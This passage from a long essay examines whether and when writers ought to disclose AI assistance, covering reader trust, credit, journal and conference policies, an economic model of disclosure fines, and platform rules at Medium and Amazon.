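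This answer is a better reason to disclose how little work went into a text than to disclose AI use itself. Someone who spent a week arguing with a chatbot and rewriting its drafts did bother to write. Furze points out that readers can't see such care on the page. He compares these writers to people in a 1990s experiment who tapped out well-known songs for listeners to identify. The tappers, who could hear the tunes in their heads, expected listeners to recognise about half of the songs, but the listeners heard only knocks and recognised 3 of 120. A writer who wants credit for careful work therefore has to describe that work rather than just label the text "AI-assisted".

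It is also uncertain how many readers would choose differently if they knew about the AI help. Abel and Johnson's readers spent about as long on a story they knew was by ChatGPT as readers who didn't know, but the researchers had asked them to read it. The argument for disclosure is strongest when a writer suspects her readers would stop reading if they knew, and stays silent for that reason.

### Credit

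Employers, editors and teachers often use texts to compare the people who wrote them. Undisclosed help for one writer distorts the comparison, and the job or prize may go to the wrong candidate. Writers being compared should therefore disclose any help that affects what the judges are trying to compare.

Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy* (2025) reports that the philosophy journal *Ethics* considers writers who present an AI tool's sentences as their own to be plagiarizing, in the sense that they take credit for work that isn't theirs. In Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines*, the journal's editor suggests thanking an AI tool for editing just as you would thank a copyeditor.

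In *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary*, Hosseini, Gordijn and colleagues (2025) question whether disclosure is necessary. They had previously supported making it mandatory, but changed their minds about help with grammar, style and readability. Researchers don't thank their word processor or the post office that delivered their samples, even though they needed both to do the work, and Hosseini and colleagues think AI editing is becoming just as ordinary.

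Nobody owes credit to a machine, but other writers can lose out when a person gets too much. A job applicant who wrote her own sample might object if a rival took credit for ChatGPT's prose. The harm depends on what the judges want to know. An employer who will let staff use AI every day may not care who drafted the sample, but one testing unaided writing has been misled. A cardiology paper earns credit mainly for its findings, so using AI to tidy the grammar hardly distorts the comparison with other papers. Help with wording matters more in a poetry competition, where the wording is most of what the judges assess.

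Hosseini and colleagues still object to undisclosed AI use when the model writes new text rather than revising the author's own. A model builds such text from what other people have published, which makes it hard to trace where an idea came from. A scholar may then lose credit because the model reproduced her argument without naming her. Disclosing AI use warns readers that the idea may have an earlier source, though it doesn't identify that scholar.

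### Shared trust

A writer who conceals AI use also makes it harder for readers to believe that other writers worked without it. Suppose 50 of 100 writers use AI. If 40 of them disclose it, only 10 of the 60 texts without a disclosure involve AI, so a reader can be 83% confident that any one of them is unaided. If only 5 disclose it, 45 of the 95 texts without a disclosure involve AI, and the reader's confidence should fall to 53%, even though the 50 writers who didn't use AI have done nothing differently.

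On this argument, concealing AI use is a kind of free-riding. The writer benefits from readers' belief that a text without a disclosure is a person's own work, while helping to make that belief less reliable. She ought to disclose because it would be unfair to take the benefit and leave the harm to others.

A writer who doesn't disclose AI help may be taking advantage of writers who do, even if one writer makes no noticeable difference. Similarly, railway passengers can complain that someone who doesn't pay his fare is taking advantage of them, even though one unpaid fare doesn't noticeably affect the railway's finances.

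A better objection is that the comparison works only when most people pay. If hardly anyone discloses, as with the newspaper articles, a writer who does takes the penalty and restores very little trust. The argument therefore supports a stronger duty to disclose for authors at ICLR, where most submissions include a disclosure, than for contributors to a local newspaper. Where few people disclose, it mainly gives editors a reason to introduce a disclosure rule.

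Disclosure also can't repair every kind of damage to trust. The Prindle Institute (2026) discusses Arandjelović's critique of a medical ethics article that he says cites invented sources and shows clear signs of AI involvement. If he is right, disclosing the use of AI would have made readers more cautious, but the article would still have misled anyone who relied on its references.

### The case against a general duty

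In 2026 the cardiologist Harlan Krumholz, editor-in-chief of the *Journal of the American College of Cardiology* (JACC), published an editorial on why the journal doesn't require authors to disclose AI help with writing. *The Responsibility of Authorship in the AI Era* (Cademartiri, 2026) explains that the editorial's central distinction is between AI used as a tool for writing and AI used as a method in research, which authors must report.

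Cademartiri, a heart-imaging specialist, argues that authors should understand the science, verify their claims and references, and take responsibility for every word. He thinks AI's role in the prose doesn't matter if they do this, and that disclosure won't help if they don't, since an invented reference is useless whether it came from ChatGPT or a tired researcher. In *A Costly Misdiagnosis*, Stefanacci would likewise ask authors whether they can defend everything they have signed, instead of whether they used AI.

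Turner (2026), in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures*, adds that reviewers have to check the evidence and references in any case. He says people make mistakes, such as citing the wrong paper, at least as often as AI does. That may be true of research papers, but in American newspapers, Russell and colleagues found false or invented claims far more often in articles that a detector had classified as AI-written.

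Holding the author responsible also helps most after someone has found a mistake. Until then, a reader has to decide how far to rely on a text she can't fully check, and knowing that the author would be to blame doesn't help her much. And a writer can take full responsibility for a eulogy's accuracy while misleading the mourners about who wrote it. The JACC argument is therefore strongest for the papers JACC publishes, where accuracy matters far more than the author's voice.

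Other medical editors disagree even about those papers. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) reports that JAMA, another leading journal, kept disclosure mandatory in August 2026. It also says authors should not use AI to generate opinion pieces or letters to the editor, because these require a person's own insight.

In some fields, people disagree about how to judge the finished text. Loi (2026), in *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, considers the view that a sound moral argument is sound however someone arrived at it. Some philosophers accept this, but others think moral inquiry also involves the inquirer's own reflection and commitments. Loi argues that authors should document their use of AI so that both kinds of reader can judge the work by their own standards. AI models drafted his paper under his direction,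 and he archived a record of the process.

Turner also objects that nobody can check disclosures. Even a perfect detector of AI-generated wording couldn't reveal that an author had asked a chatbot for an argument and then written every sentence herself. Dishonest people can leave the disclosure box unticked and avoid the explanations that people who follow the rule have to give.

This is a problem for a rule, but not necessarily for a moral duty. You ought to keep a promise to a dying friend even if nobody can check whether you did. Journals already depend on honesty that they can't easily verify. In an article reposted by the blog Awesome Capital (2026), the researcher Roy Perlis makes this point about other things that authors have to disclose. He adds that having to disclose AI use makes authors at least briefly consider that they are responsible for the whole article.

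Hosseini and colleagues point out that to help readers judge particular claims, a disclosure would have to identify the sentences the AI wrote or revised, and perhaps include the prompts. Few authors will keep such records, so most will write something like "ChatGPT was used to improve readability", which tells readers very little. But many readers don't need to know about each sentence. Readers of the divorce essay, for example, would learn most of what they want to know from one line about the chatbot's role.

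Disclosure can expose writers to prejudice. Turner cites the fiction experiments by Raj and colleagues as a reason to worry that reviewers will think less of a paper that discloses AI help before they read it. Hosseini and colleagues are particularly concerned about researchers who write English as a second language, because a disclosure may suggest to reviewers that the author isn't a native speaker, and some reviewers are biased against such authors. Cademartiri notes that native speakers benefit from fluent English without having to declare anything.

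Saying nothing may not protect these researchers either. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, describes authors who could fear that reviewers might mark down a polished paper that discloses AI help, but might also ask why whoever wrote an awkward one didn't use AI.

Hosseini and colleagues propose an optional checkbox for disclosing AI help that editors and reviewers can't see until they have accepted the paper. Readers who want the information would still get it, but it couldn't affect the decision to publish. The risk of prejudice is therefore sometimes a reason to delay disclosure rather than withhold it permanently.

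These objections rule out a duty to disclose every use of AI in every text, but writers may have a duty to disclose some uses. Turner still asks his students to disclose AI use because he wants to know which skills they have practised. But he is increasingly unsure how much he learns from their statements, since even an accurate one doesn't show whether a student learned anything.

### Where to set the threshold

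If writers sometimes have to disclose AI use, they need to know when. The International Science Council (2026) made this the first open question in its July 2026 consultation on a global standard for reporting AI use in research. Turner shows why it is hard to answer. Almost nobody would want a declaration about a corrected typo, but AI help can increase in small steps, from fixing grammar to shortening a sentence, reorganising paragraphs, suggesting an argument and writing the whole discussion section. Reasonable people will disagree about which step first requires disclosure.

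The strictest threshold requires writers to disclose any use of AI. In *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) comes close to this by telling authors to disclose whether and how they used AI. Writers can apply this threshold without judging which uses matter, provided they know when their software uses AI. But if nearly everyone uses some AI, nearly every text will carry a disclosure, and readers will learn little from it.

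In *Disclosing Artificial Intelligence Use in Scientific Research and Publication*, Resnik and Hosseini (2025) would require disclosure only when AI use is intentional and substantial. Use is intentional when someone directly uses AI for a particular purpose. As Mirończuk explains their framework, use is substantial when AI produces evidence, analysis or content that affects a study's conclusions or directly shapes the text. Disclosure is optional when AI edits the text, helps with brainstorming or comments on the author's existing ideas. Authors needn't mention minor help, such as a suggested phrase.

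Under a third threshold, writers owe readers disclosure if knowing about the AI would change how far, or for what, a reasonable reader relied on the text. This resembles a test in American securities law, where companies must not hide facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Disclosure in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Aldawsari, 2026) proposes something similar for research, with fuller disclosure for riskier uses.

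| What AI did | Any use | Intentional and substantial use | Use that would change a reasonable reader's reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked grammar | Disclose | Optional or unnecessary | Disclose only if readers are judging the writer's command of the language |
| Suggested an argument | Disclose | Disclose if it affects the conclusions; otherwise optional | Disclose if readers would credit the writer with the idea or rely on her expertise for it |
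| Wrote the draft | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose, except for routine texts such as a notice about parking |

An argument suggested by AI is the hardest case. Disclosing brainstorming is optional under Resnik and Hosseini's framework, but an idea that begins as brainstorming can become a paper's main conclusion. Mirończuk's distinction between routine and cognitive delegation helps here, because the same request to a chatbot can lead to either. A researcher who has AI collect possible references and then reads and judges each one has delegated a routine task. If she relies on the AI's output to decide which references or interpretations count, she has delegated part of her judgement.

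A writer who asks AI only to improve her style may end up with claims she didn't make. The LessWrong announcement warns that AI editing often adds qualifications and swaps words in ways that change the meaning, and that writers easily miss this. Hosseini and colleagues think we can separate editing from writing new text, because AI does what users ask, but the distinction is less clear when editing changes the meaning.

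Resnik and Hosseini designed their threshold for science, and it fits personal writing less well. Their framework makes disclosure optional when AI edits existing text for grammar, spelling or organisation, which covers most of what the chatbot did for the divorce essayist. This is sensible for a chemist, whose readers want her results, but readers of a memoir may also care about how the writer tells her story, so the same editing could affect what they rely on.

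The reliance threshold fits the arguments for disclosure best because it depends on what readers of a particular text are counting on, whether that is accuracy, sincerity or skill. But it requires writers to judge what a reasonable reader would think, and the vignette study by Fang and colleagues suggests that writers underestimate this when AI has led the work. The threshold is therefore a good guide for conscientious writers, but publishers would do better to list the uses that contributors must disclose.

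### Whether an unfair penalty excuses silence

A writer may accept that readers would want to know about the AI and still expect them to overreact. Suppose a man selling a house has repaired a roof leak well but expects buyers to worry too much about it. He should still tell them, because a sensible buyer would want to inspect the roof. He doesn't have to tell them the previous owner's religion, even if some would pay less if they knew, because a sensible buyer has no use for that fact.

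If a researcher used a chatbot only to correct her English, knowing this shouldn't change how much reviewers rely on her results. Unless a rule requires disclosure, she has no duty to give them information they could use only to treat her unfairly. But if a memoirist published an AI draft, readers have good reason to know. They may penalise her more than they should, but part of their reaction would be reasonable, and the unreasonable part doesn't excuse hiding the information.

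A very large penalty can still outweigh a weak duty to disclose, as grief did for the man with the eulogy. Someone who expects to lose her job over a lightly edited memo has a fair excuse for saying nothing. But most writers can instead describe the help precisely, tell an editor in confidence or publish their own rougher draft. That last option is much harder for people who have a disability that affects writing or who are working in a second language, so they have a better excuse for not disclosing.

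A good reason for not mentioning AI use doesn't excuse lying about it. If an editor asks whether a writer used AI, or a form requires her to state that she didn't, a false answer deceives people directly and makes true answers less believable.

Writers also have reason to be wary of deciding for themselves that a penalty would be unfair. Loi describes how honest scholars can come to underreport AI use when disclosure threatens their reputation. They may decide their use wasn't "substantial", a word nobody has defined. They may forget how much AI contributed early on, because they remember the later rewriting better. Or they may compare themselves with someone who accepts everything a chatbot produces, and conclude that they hardly used AI. Loi expects this pressure to be greatest for the most important work, where readers have most reason to want the information.

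The divorce essayist has a fairly weak duty to tell her readers about the chatbot. The events, opinions and first draft are hers, and magazine readers already expect an editor to change some of the wording. But they also value how she tells the story, and she can explain the chatbot's role in one sentence. She has a stronger duty to tell the magazine's editor, who has to answer for the essay and may know better what the magazine's readers expect. If she hopes the editor won't ask, she probably has something to disclose.

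## How penalties and labels change writers' choices

A writer may accept that she should tell readers about AI help and still not do so because she expects disclosure to hurt her. Publishers can try to change her choice by punishing concealment or by making disclosure less harmful to her. According to a well-known result in economics, they shouldn't need to do either, because readers should infer from her silence that she used AI.

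### Why silence doesn't give writers away

In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller who sells apples by the box. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. He may keep quiet, but he can't lie, because anyone can count the apples after the sale. If he says nothing, buyers should assume that the box is empty, since a seller with even three apples would gain by saying "at least three". If he says "at least six", they should assume exactly six. He therefore does best to state the true number.

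Economists call this unravelling. Sellers with full boxes say how many apples they have first, then those with slightly fewer, until only sellers of empty boxes have no reason to speak. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who can hide facts about his product but can't misreport them. Buyers who notice that he is holding something back assume it is very unfavourable, so he tells them everything.

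If writers could easily prove how much AI they had used, those who had used none would do so to avoid being mistaken for those who had. Readers would then take a lack of proof as a sign of AI use, so writers who had used AI only to correct their grammar would prove that too. Eventually only writers whose text came entirely from AI would offer no proof, and readers would infer that AI had written it all.

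This unravelling doesn't happen with AI use, because a writer can rarely prove that she used none. Readers can't check an essay for a chatbot's help the way buyers can open a box of apples. Economists would call a statement of non-use cheap talk, since anyone can make it and nobody can check it. *Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) shows that unravelling requires someone who can prove that her news is better than her audience expects, which cheap talk can't do. Readers readily believe a writer who admits using AI, however, because she has little reason to invent it.

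Some writers also don't know what their software changed, so they have nothing definite to report. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* describes earlier models in which sellers with bad news stay silent and can't be told apart from sellers who have no information. A writer who knows that AI drafted her essay can similarly stay silent and pass for someone who never noticed what a grammar checker did.

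Unravelling also requires an audience that is suspicious of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which some players could reveal or withhold private information and others guessed it. Players revealed favourable information and withheld the rest, but many guessers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of everyday emails seem to make the same mistake, since they gave senders full credit when nobody had mentioned AI. They rarely get feedback, because few senders later admit to using a chatbot.

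Grossman suggests that when nobody can check a seller's claim, such as how well a car is built, the seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns instead. The warranty will cost him more if the car is bad. A journalist could likewise promise to return her fee if anyone finds an invented quotation. This would reassure readers about her accuracy, but not about who chose the words, because a journalist who had carefully checked an AI draft could safely make the same promise.

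### Adverse selection in research

If buyers can't infer anything from a writer's silence about AI, good sellers may leave the market. The economist George Akerlof described this problem, which economists call adverse selection, in 1970 using the example of used cars. Suppose a magazine editor would pay $500 for an unaided essay and $200 for an AI-generated one, but can't tell them apart. If the editor thinks half the submissions are of each kind, the offer is $350. Writers who need $400 to make an unaided essay worth their time stop submitting, and once the editor realises this, the offer falls to $200.

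*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to research publishing. Universities and funders use a person's papers to predict what she will be able to do next. If they can't tell which papers involved AI, they may choose people skilled at using AI over people skilled at research. Recommendation letters also become less informative if AI writes them.

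One reply is that a paper's quality doesn't depend on how its author produced it. Computer help is cheating in chess because the game tests unaided thinking, but science exists to produce knowledge. Castellacci and colleagues answer that universities also have to decide whom to hire and promote, which requires separating the person's contribution from the machine's.

They doubt that voluntary disclosure can solve the problem, because disclosing hurts the author but benefits the whole research system. They conclude that disclosure needs to be mandatory, standardised and verifiable. Verifiability is the hardest of these to achieve. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that without verification, nobody can enforce a disclosure rule and reviewers have to treat every submission as possibly AI-generated. That makes reviewing more work even when the author used no AI.

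The evidence shows that AI use is common and rarely disclosed, which creates the conditions for adverse selection. It doesn't show that universities have started hiring worse researchers. If researchers will have AI for the rest of their careers, skill at using it may also be something universities should look for.

### A model of a disclosure rule

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models a platform that can require people to disclose AI use and punish anyone caught hiding it, for example by removing a text, showing it to fewer people or withholding payment. Here, any such punishment is called a "fine" to distinguish it from the disclosure penalty. The model also covers pictures and videos, but the example below is about writers.

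Some letters from earlier calculations have new meanings here.

| Letter | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | Quality of an AI text, if a human text has quality 1 | 1 |
| *c* | Writer's cost of producing a text without AI | 0.5 |
| *δ* | Fraction of that cost that remains with AI | 0.5 |
| *β* | Probability that the platform's detector is right about a text | 0.6 |
| *r* | Platform's share of the revenue | 0.3 |
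| *f* | Fraction of a text's value that remains once readers know AI produced it | Between 0 and 1 |
| *k* | Fraction of that remaining value left if the writer concealed the AI | 0.8 |
| *p* | Fine for concealment that the platform detects | 0 at first |

The value of *f* differs between writers and is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A memoirist might have a low *f* and someone who writes software tutorials a high one. Each writer chooses whichever of three options pays best:

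- No AI: (1 − *r*) − *c*
- Conceal: (1 − *r*)[*β*(*fkv* − *p*) + (1 − *β*)*v*] − *δc*
- Disclose: (1 − *r*)*fv* − *δc*

A writer who uses no AI keeps 0.7 of the revenue and bears the full cost of 0.5, leaving 0.2. A writer who discloses AI use keeps 0.7*f* and bears a cost of only 0.25, leaving 0.7*f* − 0.25. A writer who conceals it has a 60% chance of being caught. Readers value the text at 0.8*f* if the writer is caught and at 1 otherwise, so with no fine, concealment is worth 0.7(0.48*f* + 0.4) − 0.25, or 0.336*f* + 0.03.

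We can now find where writers switch from one option to another.

1. Concealment pays as well as avoiding AI when 0.336*f* + 0.03 = 0.2, so *f* is about 0.51.
2. Disclosure pays as well as concealment when 0.7*f* − 0.25 = 0.336*f* + 0.03, so *f* is about 0.77.

Writers with an *f* below 0.51 therefore avoid AI, those between 0.51 and 0.77 conceal it, and the rest disclose it.

To end concealment, the fine has to deter the writer who gains most from it. She would do equally well by avoiding AI or disclosing it, so her *f* solves 0.7*f* − 0.25 = 0.2, which gives about 0.64. Without a fine, she would get 0.246 by concealing, 0.046 more than from either honest option. She pays the fine only if caught, and it comes out of her 70% share, so a fine of *p* costs her 0.42*p* on average. A fine of 0.046 / 0.42, or about 0.11, removes her gain from concealing. Everyone with an *f* below 0.64 then avoids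 AI, and everyone above it discloses.

Slightly more than half of the people who had concealed their use of AI stop using it, and the rest start disclosing it. The table compares these outcomes with those on a platform that has no disclosure rule and labels only the AI texts its detector finds.

| Policy | No AI | AI, not disclosed | AI, disclosed | Writers' total profit | Platform's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
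| No disclosure rule | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0.274 | 0.268 |
| Rule without a fine | 51% | 26% | 23% | 0.251 | 0.269 |
| Rule with a fine of 0.11 | 64% | 0% | 36% | 0.245 | 0.281 |

The rule with a fine raises the platform's profit by about 5% and lowers writers' total profit by about 11%, compared with having no rule. The platform gains because readers value an unaided text more than a labelled AI text, and the writer bears the extra cost of producing it. Readers also learn more, because the rule with a fine eliminates unlabelled AI texts, which make up 24% of all texts when there is no rule.

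In Wu and colleagues' model, mandatory disclosure always increases transparency and lowers writers' total profit. It improves the average quality of texts if AI writes worse than people, but can lower quality if AI writes better, because disclosure discourages some people from using AI.

The rule benefits the platform only when AI's quality and its cost savings are both moderate. If the other numbers in the example stay the same, the platform benefits when *v* is between about 0.64 and 1.36. Below that range, nobody uses AI, so the rule changes nothing. Above it, AI texts are so valuable that the platform loses more from labelling them than it gains from discouraging them.

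The size of the cost savings matters more as AI gets better. At *v* = 1, the rule benefits the platform with any saving, but at *v* = 1.3 it does so only if AI cuts costs by between about 42% and 80%. If the savings are smaller, writers use AI mainly where readers accept it, so the platform gains little by discouraging its use. If they are larger, most writers keep using AI under the rule, and the labels just make readers value their work less.

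The best fine for the platform also changes as AI improves. At first the platform wants to deter all concealment, then it tolerates some, and eventually it sets no fine. It's hard to say which stage AI prose has reached, because *v* measures how much readers engage with a text, not how highly they rate it. In *Bot or not*, readers rated AI stories about 6% higher than human ones. If engagement followed ratings, *v* would be about 1.06, well inside the range where the rule suits the platform.

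### What the model leaves out

In the model, readers give full credit to any text without a label. But with no disclosure rule, AI writes more than a third of the unlabelled texts in the example. Readers might eventually become suspicious, like the Amazon reviewers studied in *Is This Book AI-Generated?* If they then valued every unlabelled text 10% less, the profit of a writer who used no AI would fall by about a third, from 0.2 to 0.13.

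A disclosure rule that removed this suspicion would help her, but the model doesn't include that benefit. Its finding that writers' total profit always falls is therefore less certain than it seems. The finding fits personal emails, whose readers rarely think about AI, better than it fits books for sale or academic articles.

The model also keeps each writer's *f* fixed, no matter how many other people disclose or what they used AI for. Schilke and Reimann's account of legitimacy predicts that readers will object less as AI use seems more normal. If so, a rule that made disclosure common could raise *f* over time. Writers in the model either use AI or don't, so the divorce essayist would get the same label as someone who published a chatbot's first draft.

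Another assumption is that writers who are wrongly flagged can clear their names through a free appeal. Suppose instead that they can't appeal, and that readers and the platform treat them as if they had concealed AI use. The example's detector wrongly flags 40% of writers who use no AI, so a memoirist with an *f* of 0.3 who used none would lose 0.04 on average instead of making a profit of 0.2.

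Detectors now wrongly flag human writing far less often. *Flow-by-Flow* cites an early test in which widely used detectors flagged more than half of the essays by non-native English writers, whereas Pangram wrongly flagged only about one opinion piece in a thousand. At that rate, false flags would hardly affect the average writer's profit, but they could still ruin a few people.

The fine would also be unnecessary if the detector in the example were right at least 74% of the time, because the loss of readers' trust after being caught would then be enough to end concealment. But the same 64% of writers would still avoid AI, because better detection doesn't make readers kinder to people who disclose.

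Platforms may not impose serious fines. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which compares social media platforms' policies, reports that platforms enforce disclosure rules less strictly than other content rules. Such platforms are closer to the table's second row, where about a quarter of writers conceal their AI use.

Finally, the model has only one platform. A writer with an *f* of 0.6 earns 0.2 under the rule with a fine, but would earn 0.28 on an otherwise identical platform without a rule, so she might move. Readers who dislike AI might move the other way. This split could suit both groups, but it would make the rule less effective, because many of the writers it was meant to influence would have left.

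### Fines don't reward honesty

A fine only lowers the payoff for concealing AI help. The payoff for disclosing it, (1 − *r*)*fv* − *δc*, doesn't depend on the fine, the detector or the loss of trust after being caught.

Without a fine, a writer with an *f* of 0.7 earns about 0.27 by concealing and 0.24 by disclosing. The fine cuts her earnings from concealing to 0.22, so she discloses and earns less than before. A writer with an *f* of 0.6 earns 0.23 by concealing without a fine. The fine makes that unprofitable, and disclosing would earn her only 0.17, so she gives up AI and earns 0.2. A publisher that wants less AI use may be happy with both results, but one that only wants openness has discouraged the second writer from using AI for no good reason.

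Wu and colleagues don't consider rewarding disclosure, but we can use their formulas to estimate the effect. Suppose readers halved their discount for writers who disclosed AI use themselves, so that a writer with an *f* of 0.6 kept 0.8 of her text's value. Nobody would then conceal AI use, even without a fine. About 71% of writers would use AI and disclose it, and writers' total profit would rise to 0.289, higher than under any policy in the table.

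However, the platform's profit would fall to 0.262, because more people would use AI and readers would still value AI-assisted texts somewhat less. A platform that cares only about its own revenue therefore has reason to choose fines, even where writers would be better off if it made disclosure less harmful. A journal or magazine with other aims could choose differently.

### Asking every writer

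If only people who used AI have to make a statement, a writer can conceal AI use by leaving the statement out, but if everyone has to say whether and how they used it, she has to tell a direct lie, which some people who would stay silent won't do. A statement also attracts less attention when every text has one. An editor interviewed for *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure*, a study of journals on the education of health professionals, wanted a statement that "confirms whether or not AI has been used".

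At the machine-learning conference ICLR, 64% of submissions for 2026 included a statement about AI use, and the conference made the statement mandatory for 2027. Leysen and colleagues read the statements in 160 of the 2027 submissions, and none said that the authors had used no AI. In 24 of those submissions, AI had done research work, such as running experiments, largely on its own.

Authors could have falsely denied using AI when they answered the compulsory question, but apparently few did. This is encouraging, although machine-learning researchers have less reason than novelists to be embarrassed about AI. We also can't tell how many understated what AI did.

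A universal statement could protect authors even if reviewers remained biased. If a conference accepts a fixed share of papers by ranking, it would accept the same papers if every paper lost the same number of points. But Leysen and colleagues found that AI reviewers lowered some papers' ratings more than others, so some authors could still lose their places.

The easiest way to get around a universal disclosure rule is to paste in a stock statement, like the one that appeared in 95 ICLR submissions. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* proposes that every author of a paper sign a checklist of possible AI uses. This would make it harder to overlook a use or blame a co-author for the omission, but someone could still tick the wrong boxes on purpose.

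### Keeping statements from the judges

Reviewers and editors can't mark work down for a disclosure they haven't seen. Mohapatra and Pruthi suggest hiding statements about language help from reviewers, to protect authors who aren't native English speakers. Leysen and colleagues suggest that conferences consider withholding all AI statements from AI reviewers. They compare this to double-blind review, in which reviewers don't know who the authors are. Hosseini and colleagues' hidden checkbox would work the same way.

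Withholding a disclosure statement helps only if the judge can't change her decision after reading it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of AI-generated art, cites earlier research in which people judged a work without knowing its origin, then lowered their evaluations when they learned that AI had made it. The Japanese readers who rated writers before and after a disclosure similarly lowered their ratings. An editor should therefore record her decision before she opens the statement, and change it only for a reason the magazine has announced in advance, such as a ban on AI drafts.

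Under this arrangement, reviewers may not know that an AI agent ran a paper's experiments, even though they may have good reason to check such a paper more carefully. The journal could give the statement to a separate person who checks the data and code but doesn't rate the paper. Authors can also reveal their AI use by mentioning their methods elsewhere. In a few of the papers used by Leysen and colleagues, the AI reviewers noticed that the text contradicted the statement the researchers had inserted.

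Readers have to see the disclosure at some point, so a writer can't avoid the public's reaction to it. A magazine could put the disclosure at the end of an essay so that people read with an open mind, but that would be too late for those who want to use it to decide whether to read the essay.

### Describing degrees of use

Aldawsari criticises journals for using yes-or-no statements about AI use. Mohapatra and Pruthi propose a disclosure template based on their survey of computer scientists. Authors would have to disclose AI use for tasks where the scientists rated the need for disclosure at least 3.5 out of 5. Disclosure would be recommended for tasks rated from 2.5 to 3.5, such as writing code or drafting parts of a paper, and optional for the rest, including editing for readability. Authors would also explain how they had checked the AI's work.

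The template also reflects the survey's finding that the scientists saw more need for disclosure, by about half a point on the five-point scale, when AI had taken the lead and the author had checked its work only loosely. They saw less need, by nearly as much, when the author had led and checked closely. A list of tasks alone would not show who led or how closely the author checked.

The evidence for graded descriptions is better than the evidence for the other designs. Readers of headlines stopped penalising the AI label once they learned that AI had only polished the text, and none of the six AI reviewers detectably penalised authors who described light or moderate help. In the model, an exact description raises *f* for people who used AI lightly. It doesn't help someone who let AI write everything, but readers may have good reason to value her text less.

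Penalties also give people a reason to understate their use of AI. Some of the AI reviewers penalised work by an AI agent, so an author whose agent ran the experiments has an incentive to write only that AI "helped" with them. Leysen and colleagues point out that such wording could describe any share of the work. They had to classify vague statements at the lowest level of AI use that fit the wording, and a generous reviewer might do the same. A form with fixed questions, such as "Did AI choose which experiments to run?", would leave less room for understatement than an open text box. An author could still lie on the form, but she could no longer justify an understatement to herself as brevity.

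### Proving how a text was written

If writers could prove how they worked, the apple-box reasoning would apply again. *Disclosure is not documentation* proposes a framework for researchers to document their use of AI instead of only declaring it. A writer could go further and let software record every keystroke, pasted passage and chatbot request, and a publisher could check the record.

*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that unravelling can still happen when such proof has a moderate cost. It breaks down only if proving the truth would leave some people worse off than if everyone assumed the worst of them. Suppose a magazine pays $100 for a poem that it knows a person wrote and $40 for one it assumes is by AI. Poets will still pay for proof as long as it costs less than $60.

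A recording of someone typing may not prove that they wrote the text without AI. A writer could generate an essay on her phone and retype it on her computer, adding some pauses and deletions. An AI agent could probably imitate a typing record too, or produce a convincing set of early drafts. The recording also can't show whether the central idea came from a chatbot on another device. Requiring a recording would make cheating more laborious, which might deter people who use AI to save time, but not someone who expects a large prize.

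If the records did work, they would also put pressure on honest writers. Readers would assume that anyone who didn't provide one had hidden their use of AI, including people who write in notebooks and people who don't want a company to record how they write. A publisher could reduce this pressure by asking for a record only when it has a specific reason to doubt a text, but writers who hadn't kept one then couldn't answer the accusation.

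### Ranking disclosed work equally

A platform could also promise not to reduce a text's audience because its writer disclosed AI use. Readers' own reactions would still do harm, but the platform wouldn't add to it. A journal could promise that a statement about language help won't affect its decision. That would partly address Matsubara's complaint that medical journals don't say clearly how they evaluate disclosures.

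The promise may be hard to keep because many platforms recommend texts that attract clicks. If readers click less often on texts with an AI label, the software will show those texts to fewer people, even if nobody designed it to use the label. A platform could avoid this by showing the disclosure only after a reader opens the text, but that again delays information some people want before they start reading.

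If a platform ranks stories the same whether or not they disclose AI help, someone could post 200 generated stories a day, follow the rule by disclosing every one, and take attention from people who post one a month. A daily posting limit would deal with this better than demoting every story with a disclosure, although some people would open extra accounts to get around it.

Writers also need a reason to believe the promise, which is as easy to make as a statement that no AI was used. A journal could test itself by hiding the AI statements from a randomly chosen half of its reviewers. If it published the difference between the two groups' ratings, authors would know how much an honest statement was likely to lower their ratings.

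## Disclosure rules in use and how they treat writers who comply

Few disclosure rules in force in late 2026 include an assurance that answering honestly won't hurt the writer. Most list what writers must disclose and the penalties for not complying. How much a writer risks by complying depends largely on who sees her disclosure and whether the publisher holds it against her.

### Medium, Amazon and Archive of Our Own

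Medium, a website where anyone can publish essays, treats disclosed AI writing better than concealed AI writing but worse than human writing. Under rules that took effect in May 2024, writers may not put AI-generated text behind its paywall, even if they disclose it. Outside the paywall, a disclosed AI story can get ordinary distribution but not "Boost", in which curators highlight selected stories. An undisclosed AI story reaches only people who already follow the writer or the publication, according to Plagiarism Today's *Medium Sets New Policies on AI-Generated Writing*.

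A writer who publishes for free on Medium reaches more readers by disclosing AI-generated text than by getting caught hiding it. The rule is harder on writers who want to earn money. *Medium Won't Let AI-Generated Content Behind Partner Paywall* reports that a paywalled story can earn money once a subscriber has read it for 30 seconds, and that writers who put fully AI-generated text behind the paywall may lose their place in the payment programme. Writers can therefore earn money from such text only by concealing it, and only until Medium notices.

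Amazon asks everyone who uses Kindle Direct Publishing, its self-publishing service, whether a book contains AI-generated text, images or translations. It counts text as AI-generated if an AI tool produced the wording, even if the author edited it heavily. Authors don't have to declare AI that helped them brainstorm or edit their own writing. The divorce essayist could therefore write a whole memoir by the same method without declaring the AI's help, while a novelist who rewrote most of a chatbot's draft would have to declare it.

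When Amazon began asking authors about their use of AI in September 2023, it didn't show the answers to shoppers. Hiding the answers protects authors who disclose using AI from readers' reactions, but it doesn't help readers who want to know about AI use, or authors who used none and want readers to believe it. An author also can't tell whether her answer affects how prominently Amazon displays her book. If she answers falsely, Amazon may remove the book or close her account.

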